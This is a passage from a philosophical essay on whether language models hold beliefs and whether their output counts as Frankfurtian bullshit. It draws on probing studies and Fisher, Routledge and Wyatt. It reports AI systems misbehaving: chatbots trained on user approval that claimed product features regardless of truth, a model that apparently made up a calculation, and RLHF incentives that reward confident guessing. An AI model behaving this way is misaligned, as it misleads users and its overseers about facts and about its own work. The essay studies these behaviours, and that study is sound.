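An experiment in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) bears on whether models can separate a content from the attitude someone takes to it. The researchers told models that a cup is red but that Anna believes it is blue. Capable models answered "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup, and the researchers traced this ability to two separable mechanisms. A system that only associated words would have trouble keeping the colours apart, since both occur with the same cup.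 But the facts came from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about the stored knowledge on which Mácha's argument mainly rests.

Mácha also argues from Donald Davidson's principle of charity. According to Davidson, we can interpret a creature's beliefs only if we take most of them to be true and consistent, because we can understand errors only against a background of agreement. Mácha thinks that language models say too many false things to pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein apply the same principle differently. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than monetary policy. Capable models are right about simple, well-known facts often enough for interpretation to begin. Their frequent errors about obscure people and papers do not prevent it, just as a speaker's bad guesses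 about quantum computing would not prevent us from interpreting that speaker.

Mácha replies to such comparisons that people make errors within a system of beliefs that can justify claims, while a model produces all its output by one statistical mechanism. This reply is hard to accept as it stands, because the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied calculated one answer and apparently made up another.

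### Representations without settled dispositions to act

Even if models represent propositions, they may not act on them as a believer would. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representation and action as separate questions. They survey philosophical theories of representation and find that language models meet the main condition of each. Models have internal states that carry information about the world, cause their outputs, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and emerged through selection during training.

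Their main case study is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received strings such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them, so it must have been keeping track of the board.

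Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about action. Nearly every theory explains belief as some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. A chatbot acts by producing text, so the question is whether its text is stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Some evidence points towards stable dispositions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes, and compared the attribute a model said was most important with the one its choices depended on. The choices followed structured priorities, which the models reported only imperfectly.

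Other results seem to point the opposite way. Minerva-7B usually went along with a falsehood that the prompt presupposed, but rarely did so when asked for the truth. This would show an unstable disposition only if the disposition in question were to state the truth. A polite guest who never corrects the host but answers direct questions honestly would behave in much the same way, and we would readily attribute beliefs to the guest. The same applies to the chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained to please customers, whose sales talk was quite predictable even though it became less dependent on the facts.

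Researchers could test for belief by changing only the internal signal and keeping the goal fixed. Suppose a chatbot has to book the cheapest train, and its activations encode that the 9:40 costs less than the 10:15. If reversing this signal makes it book the 10:15, and the same change affects which train it picks when told to find the most expensive one, then a single state is guiding action toward different goals, which would support calling it a belief. A state that only made the word "9:40" more likely would not have both effects.

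### Believing a statement or accepting it

A defence lawyer may treat a client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot show whether a model believes a statement or only accepts it. Like beliefs, acceptances influence behaviour, occur in many domains and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

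According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Telling them apart requires changing both the evidence and the stakes and observing the effect. A probe that sorts statements into true and false on a fixed dataset changes neither, so its results cannot distinguish belief from acceptance.

This is a good objection to the usual way of testing probes, but it doesn't exclude probes from a better experiment. Researchers could put a model in the position of the lawyer's assistant and record the probability that a probe gives to "The client was at home that night". These invented scores show what each hypothesis would predict:

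| What the model has to do | If the probe detects belief | If the probe detects acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the speech for the defence | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Privately estimate the risk of losing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Draft the speech after phone records place the client elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Existing experiments resemble parts of this design, but their results conflict. Playing a character is a clear case of accepting something for a purpose. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play historical figures, the figures' false beliefs scored barely higher on a truth probe than before training, as one would expect if the probe detected belief. But in von Klinski and colleagues' obedience test, a standard truth probe nearly always favoured the obedient wrong answer, so it seems to have detected what was acceptable for the task. Whether a truth direction corresponds to belief or acceptance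 may therefore depend on the probe, even in the same model.

Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In the work on Othello-GPT, the results depended heavily on whether probes classified squares by the colour of the disc or by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, a truth probe might be detecting a category that has no simple name in English.

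Language models may have fragmented beliefs, which guide behavior in some situations but not in others. A commuter may take a short cut every morning and still fail to mention it when a visitor asks for directions. On this view, finding out what somebody believes requires observing them in many situations, because each may bring out a different belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* describes something similar in language models. The momentary state that governed whether a model took back its answer often conflicted with the model's response when asked about the fact directly.

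Acceptance could explain that conflict if a model treats the answer it has just given as settled for the rest of the conversation, but so could fragmentation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a state must be over time to count as a belief, though they suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. A commuter's knowledge of the short cut is still a belief, even if it guides the commuter only in some situations. If the same is true of language models, a probe can reveal what a model believes while it is writing an answer, but researchers cannot assume that the same belief will guide its next one.

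## Whether a truth-sensitive model can still be a bullshitter

People can know that what they say is false and still not care whether it is true. Frankfurt came to accept this about twenty years after his original essay. Advertisers, he wrote, generally decide what to say without caring about the truth, but some of them also know unwelcome facts about the product and "end up not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well". Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, read this as a concession that lying and bullshitting can overlap.

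A chatbot could be in the same position as these advertisers, so showing that it has beliefs would not refute the charge of bullshit. It would refute only a narrower charge, based on the oldest formal definition of bullshit. Caminada proposed this definition in 2009, and *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reproduces it:

C p ∧ ¬B p ∧ ¬B ¬p

The speaker states p but believes neither that p is true nor that it is false. This description fits the rental agent who has never been on the street at night, but not the advertisers who know the facts.

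### Four senses of indifference

Suppose a tour guide tells visitors that a house is older than the church next door. The guide may have no idea when anyone built the house. Or he may have read the date in the town records, but say whatever comes to mind. A more careful guide uses the date when a visitor is holding a guidebook and forgets about it otherwise. Another always gives the right answer, but only because the tour company pays a bonus for accuracy. One could call any of these guides indifferent to truth, in four different senses:

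| Sense of indifference | The guide | Evidence that could refute it for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | has no information about the date | Probes that pass transfer tests |
| Disuse | has the information, but it makes no difference to what he says | Interventions on the truth signal, and comparisons of the signal with ordinary answers |
| Truth only as a means | uses the date when it helps him to convince people | Tests in which a falsehood would convince people just as well |
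| Truth not valued for its own sake | is always accurate, but for the bonus | Possibly none |

Ignorance amounts to indifference to truth only if the speaker makes a claim without knowing whether it is true. Nobody would accuse a guide of bullshitting for admitting that he doesn't know a date.

Most experiments on truth directions test whether models have information about truth and whether they use it. Marks and Tegmark steered a model into labelling a false statement "TRUE", which showed that information about truth can affect an output. Because the task was to label statements correctly, the experiment did not show what the model would do if a falsehood served its purpose better.

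It is hard to say what evidence would show that a model values truth for its own sake. Researchers might find a model that states the truth even when this lowers its reward and brings it no other benefit, but a critic could still attribute this to a habit left by earlier training that rewarded truthful answers. People would often fail this standard too. As Stokke and Fallis point out, we rarely say something only because it is true, since we usually also want to persuade, comfort or advise someone. Defining bullshit as anything said without valuing truth for its own sake would therefore include most honest conversation.

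### Four speakers

The other senses of indifference affect what a speaker says. For example, four guides might be asked, "Is this house older than the church?" The honest guide gives the true answer, and the lying guide wants visitors to believe the opposite. The ignorant bullshitter doesn't know the dates and bases the answer on how old the house looks, because visitors will find that plausible. The informed bullshitter does the same despite knowing the dates.

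| Guide | House is older and looks older | House is older but looks newer | House is newer but looks older | House is newer and looks newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "older" | "older" | "newer" | "newer" |
| Lying | "newer" | "newer" | "older" | "older" |
| Ignorant bullshitter | "older" | "newer" | "older" | "newer" |
| Informed bullshitter | "older" | "newer" | "older" | "newer" |

The honest guide and the two bullshitters give the same answer when a house's appearance matches its age. Telling them apart requires holding plausibility fixed while varying the truth, for example by asking about two houses that both look older when only one is. The honest guide and the liar then change their answers from one house to the other, while the bullshitters give the same answer for both.

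The ignorant bullshitter and the informed one give identical answers throughout, so only evidence about their internal states could distinguish them. Probes provide such evidence for language models. A successful probe can therefore rule out that a model is an ignorant bullshitter, but not that it is an informed one.

The simulated shop of Liang and colleagues comes close to testing whether a model's claims depend on the truth when the listener can't check them. The customer sees only the prices, so the claim that a product has some feature is equally plausible to the customer whether or not it is true. Before training on user satisfaction, Llama-3-8b mostly made the claim only when it was true. Afterwards it usually made the claim either way, though still more often when it was true, so it had moved most of the way towards bullshitting. The truth was in the model's prompt, so the result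 concerns facts the model had just read, not facts stored in its weights.

Ordinary lies are harder to classify, because most liars don't want people to believe a falsehood for its own sake. Stokke and Fallis describe Louise, who wants to sell an umbrella and tells a customer that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year, though she believes the opposite. Jerry tells a friend that he is having dinner with his mother, because he would rather stay at home and watch television. Both would have said the same thing if it had been true, so their answers would look like the bullshitters' in the table. Yet many people feel that Louise is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying.

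Stokke and Fallis tentatively suggest that Louise and Jerry differ in their reasons for speaking. On their account, speakers are not guided by the truth if they would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not they believed it. Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella in either case. If Jerry really had plans with his mother, he would say so because it was true. They admit that a critic could ask why Louise, if she believed what she said about the rain, wouldn't also say it because it was true.

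If they are right, researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it is bullshitting. They also need to know what produced those answers. Maps of individual answers, like those Lindsey and colleagues made, could help. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a vacuum cleaner is quiet. Researchers could compare the map of that answer when the vacuum cleaner is quiet with the map when it is noisy. If the same features, such as ones for what the customer wants to hear, produced the claim in both cases, the chatbot would resemble Louise. If the product list produced the claim when it was true, but the customer's wishes produced it when it was false, the chatbot would be more like Jerry.

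### Why beating chance is not enough

Hicks and colleagues accept that a chatbot is right more often than chance would predict, but they point out that a good bullshitter is too. The example of the guides supports them. Suppose a town has 100 houses, half of them older than the church, and 80 look their age:

| | Looks older | Looks newer |
|---|---|---|
| Is older | 40 | 10 |
| Is newer | 10 | 40 |

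A guide who answers based on how each house looks will be right about 80 of the 100 houses. If he also knows all the dates, his claims correlate with his beliefs at 0.6, and his Bullshit Index is only 0.4. But he calls every house that looks older "older", including the ten that are newer. Once we know how a house looks, we learn nothing more about its age from his answer.

Neither high accuracy nor a correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims refutes the charge that the model is indifferent to truth. Refuting it would require evidence that the model's answers depend on truth in a way that plausibility does not explain.

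Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, draws a related contrast between lies and bullshit. Suppose a friend always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and says "three hours" because it sounds impressively low, we can't infer anything. Lies have some connection to the truth, and a listener who knows the connection can use a lie to infer something about the truth.

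This contrast is hard to reconcile with the defence that bullshitters can beat chance. Visitors who can't see the houses could learn a lot from a guide who goes by how they look. By Landes's standard, neither his answers nor a chatbot's would then be pure bullshit. Someone who has no idea which of two rivers is longer will usually do better by asking a chatbot than by guessing. Both answers are equally plausible to that person, so the chatbot can't have picked the right one just because it sounded more convincing to them.

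A defender of the charge can reply that the test should compare true and false statements that are equally likely as text, rather than equally plausible to the user. On this view, a model goes by what is likely in human writing, much as the guide goes by looks, and likely text is often true. Marks and Tegmark used a similar control for likely text when studying the internal signal, but there is less evidence about the claims a chatbot makes in ordinary conversation.

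### Whether indifference requires a mind

Landes also argues, more simply, that a language model only predicts likely next words, so it doesn't care about giving the right answer, whether or not it names the right capital of Canada. Landes writes that "there's nothing there to do the caring" and concludes that the model is bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues reason the same way in the first half of their argument by cases, where they suppose that ChatGPT has no intentions.

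Evidence about activations cannot refute this argument, because it treats any absence of concern as indifference. But the argument would also apply to a machine without intentions that prints only theorems it has proved. Such a machine would be a soft bullshitter, meaning one with no intention to mislead, because it doesn't intend to convey truths, even though it never prints a falsehood. Hicks and colleagues might accept this, since they hold that chatbots bullshit even when their output is true. However, they also recommend "bullshit" over "hallucination" as a guide to a chatbot's behaviour. If the word applies equally to the theorem printer and to a chatbot that invents court cases, it doesn't help anyone decide which of them to trust.

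Other philosophers start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. Tigard (2025) argues in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* that recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. Their outputs may resemble bullshit, but the models lack the aims that Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. Wyatt reports that Gunkel and Coghlan add that a human bullshitter can at least care about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a language model can. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all such mental metaphors in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, arguing that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they get facts wrong, and that none of these words helps us understand the errors.

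In the magazine article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting. The comparison is imperfect because people take a chatbot's output as answers to questions, which they don't do with an actor's lines. Hicks and colleagues rely on the fact that people treat ChatGPT's output this way when they distinguish it from a rock.

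People who agree that models have no minds can still disagree about whether models are indifferent to truth. Some take a lack of concern to be enough for indifference, while others think only something that could have cared can be indifferent. Experiments can't settle this, since it is a disagreement about how to use the word "indifferent".

### Training on approval

The argument in *The Polite Liar* doesn't depend on whether models have minds. It counts a statement as bullshit when the confidence of the statement depends on how it will impress the audience and not on the evidence. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback systematically produces bullshit, because raters prefer complete, polished answers to admissions of ignorance. For example, a chatbot with no access to shipping data may tell a customer that a package will arrive "within 3-5 business days". *The Polite Liar*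 concludes that in this kind of training "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers.

This is a conceptual argument without new data, and the conclusion is too strong. Raters notice some errors, and truth has a weight in the reward to the extent that they do. Suppose a confident answer earns one point unless the rater notices that it is wrong, in which case it earns nothing, and "I don't know" always earns 0.3 points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right and raters notice a share d of errors, then:

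expected reward for answering = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p)

| Share of errors that raters notice | Reward for a true answer | Average reward for a false answer | When "I don't know" earns more than answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | never |
| 40% | 1 | 0.6 | never |
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 | when p is below 12.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | when p is below 30% |

*The Polite Liar* describes the first row. In the second row, training favours true answers over false ones but also teaches the model to guess even when it is almost certain to be wrong. Under this reward, answering "I don't know" is never worthwhile unless raters notice more than 70% of errors.

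OpenAI partly agrees with this diagnosis. Wyatt quotes its 2025 statement that standard training and evaluation procedures "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Developers can change this incentive. *The Polite Liar* itself cites earlier work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, though users found them less helpful. Some post-training (the last row of the table) also checks answers automatically, as with arithmetic. The tendency to guess is not fixed, since it fell sharply between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

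If raters notice a larger share of errors in some subjects than in others, training on their ratings will reward accuracy more in those subjects. A model trained this way might be accurate about arithmetic but unreliable about obscure legal history. Researchers could test for this by asking equally difficult questions, some easier for raters to check than others, and comparing how often the model contradicts its own truth signal. If it did so only on questions that raters can't check, truth would matter to its answers only as a means to better ratings. But training might also produce a habit of accuracy that carries over to subjects where raters miss more errors.

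*The Polite Liar* makes a further point that survives this objection. A model can be well calibrated and still mislead people. For example, it might be 70% confident in each of 50 answers and get 35 of them right, which is perfect calibration. But if it states all 50 as plain facts, users have no way of knowing that they should doubt any of them. *The Polite Liar* therefore proposes a Confidence-Evidence Ratio:

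Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from the evidence

A ratio near 1 means the wording is as confident as the evidence justifies, and a much higher ratio means it is overconfident. *The Polite Liar* concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure how well the evidence supports an answer. A well-calibrated probe might serve as a rough substitute. If the probe gives an answer a 60% probability of being true, but the wording conveys 95% confidence, the ratio is about 1.6. The model would then have information about its uncertainty but not use it in its wording. This is disuse even if the information helped the model choose the answer.

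### Truth as a means

Suppose a model uses its truth signal only because doing so earned it reward during training. Whether this makes it a bullshitter depends on how closely the reward correlates with truth.

A weather forecaster whose pay depends only on accuracy may not care about truth for its own sake, but she still has to try to get her forecasts right, because sounding plausible isn't enough. The rental agent earns his commission by convincing people, so the truth about the nightclub matters to him only if the customer might find out. Both use truth as a means, but we call only the agent a bullshitter, because his aim gives him a reason to say something false whenever that would work better.

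On this reading, a chatbot that learned from automatic checks is more like the forecaster, and one that learned from the approval of easily impressed users is more like the agent. But the comparison holds only if a model's aims match its rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about natural selection is a reason to doubt this, since selection favoured reproduction and still produced people who track truth for other reasons. The same point weakens the opposite argument, that models must care about truth because developers reward correct answers. In either case, one has to look at what the model does when the true answer is not the rewarded one.

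Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer that uses truth without any commitment to stating it. After a false statement, its truth signal makes the correct answer less likely. A chatbot built on such a model could use its truth signal in every answer and still make false statements whenever the conversation so far resembled an unreliable document.

### What chatbots are for

In the second half of their argument by cases, Hicks and colleagues allow that ChatGPT might have intentions, but hold that these would come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. Landes similarly thinks that chatbots are working as intended when they produce inaccurate answers. Whether they are right depends on how one decides what an artefact is for.

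Routledge disputes the argument partly on these grounds, using theories of function by the philosopher Larry Wright and by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. On Wright's theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Houkes and Vermaas instead tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it.

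Neither theory clearly supports the claim that chatbots are for convincing people. Accuracy helps explain why companies keep building chatbots, because it is part of what makes them attractive for search and customer service. Plans for using them also vary. Someone who asks about the side effects of a medicine uses the chatbot as a source of facts, while a student who hands in its essay as their own uses it to pass for a diligent author. So the same program could have different functions on different occasions.

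Routledge also compares language models to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it indirectly tracks geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that calling such a system indifferent to truth is misleading.

The compass analogy shows that something can be reliable without responding to truth directly, but it doesn't show that the system is sensitive to truth. The needle follows the magnetic field even where magnetic north differs from geographic north, and it wouldn't move if the geographic pole moved while the field stayed fixed. The compass behaves like the guide who goes by looks, except that it isn't trying to impress anyone. A language model that followed only the likelihood of text would be reliable in the same limited way, and would go wrong on popular misconceptions.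 The evidence that models carry a truth signal separate from likelihood supports Routledge's conclusion better than the compass does.

An artefact can also fail to perform its function. A broken compass, for example, is still for finding north. Even if everyone agreed that chatbots are for stating facts, a particular chatbot might produce its answers without regard to whether they are true.

### Fisher's test

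Fisher, a philosopher who replied to Hicks and colleagues in 2024, defines bullshit without referring to minds or purposes. Fisher agrees that language models behave much like human bullshitters, but doubts that something without intentions can be indifferent or even say anything. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

Fisher therefore defines bullshitting by the speaker's procedure rather than the speaker's attitude. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it hasn't first assessed for truth or falsity. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes requests for stories, where nobody expects reliable information. On this definition, a model that generates the next word without any constraint is bullshitting, even if its answer is right.

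A system can stop bullshitting by checking its answers. It might compare a draft with online sources before showing it to the user, retrieve a statement from a database, or send a calculation to a program such as Wolfram Alpha. This holds even if the source is poor and the answer is false, just as a person who sincerely repeats a bad newspaper's error isn't bullshitting. Whether a model's answers are bullshit therefore depends on the system that produces them, and can change when a developer adds a check.

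Fisher gives the example of a question about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT responded by describing a garden party in the summer of 1992, complete with laughing onlookers. A month later, it replied that it knew of no such incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but further training might instead have made it more likely to decline questions about unfamiliar events. Lindsey and colleagues found a default like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That mechanism depends on whether a topic is familiar, not whether a particular answer is true, so it is unclear whether it would meet Fisher's standard.

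The checks Fisher describes mostly take place outside the language model, because he assumes that, as far as anyone knows, next-word prediction doesn't involve assessing truth. Evidence about activations bears directly on this assumption. If sending a sum to Wolfram Alpha keeps an answer from being bullshit, then working it out correctly inside the model should too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer for the square root of 0.64 would pass this test, but the cosine it made up would fail. Whether a model is bullshitting would then depend on the particular answer as well as the system.

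An internal truth signal counts as an assessment in Fisher's sense only if it is present before the decisive word and affects the choice of that word. The signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the end of an answer comes too late to check that answer, and part of the signal that Jang and colleagues found appears only after someone asks for a verdict.

However, Fisher's definition covers only whether the system has assessed the statement, not whether the assessment affected what it said. The informed tour guide has looked up the date and ignores it, so he isn't bullshitting under the definition as worded. Neither is a chatbot that reads in the product list that a vacuum cleaner is noisy and tells the customer that it is quiet. Fisher's explanation of the definition is better on this point, because it includes whether available evidence for or against a statement constrains what the system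 will say. With that requirement added, a model avoids bullshitting only if it both has information about truth and uses it in choosing its answer.

### Judging the answer instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to judge a chatbot by its outputs, not by how it produces them. As Wyatt presents their argument, they agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but object that on Hicks and colleagues' account everything chatbots produce is bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a list of five nonexistent philosophy articles supplied by ChatGPT with a review in which Claude finds serious flaws that the draft's author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, and they could do so without knowing anything about either model's activations.

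Examples of bullshit that tracks the truth also favour this approach. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, uses such examples against Frankfurt's account. In one that Wyatt retells, a waiter in a pompous restaurant describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer gets sardines in oil. The name depends on what is in the dish, and an experienced diner could work out the contents from it. The name is still bullshit, because it makes something ordinary sound impressive. A chatbot with an excellent truth signal could write the same way.

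In Wyatt's simplified version of Cova's account, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims, and a system is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model is disposed to produce bullshit then depends on the situation. A model that has read only medical articles and has been trained to answer every question is likely to produce bullshit if someone asks when Sally Hemings was born. A model that has read widely about early American history and answers only when it has the information is unlikely to do so. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense".

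This account classifies the invented articles and the useful review sensibly, but it loses Frankfurt's distinction between caring about the truth and being indifferent to it. A careful doctor's wrong diagnosis would count as bullshit if it did nothing to further the patient's inquiry, even though it was an honest mistake. The tour guide who has read the dates but ignores them would not be bullshitting, because going by looks gives visitors the right answer for 80 houses out of 100.
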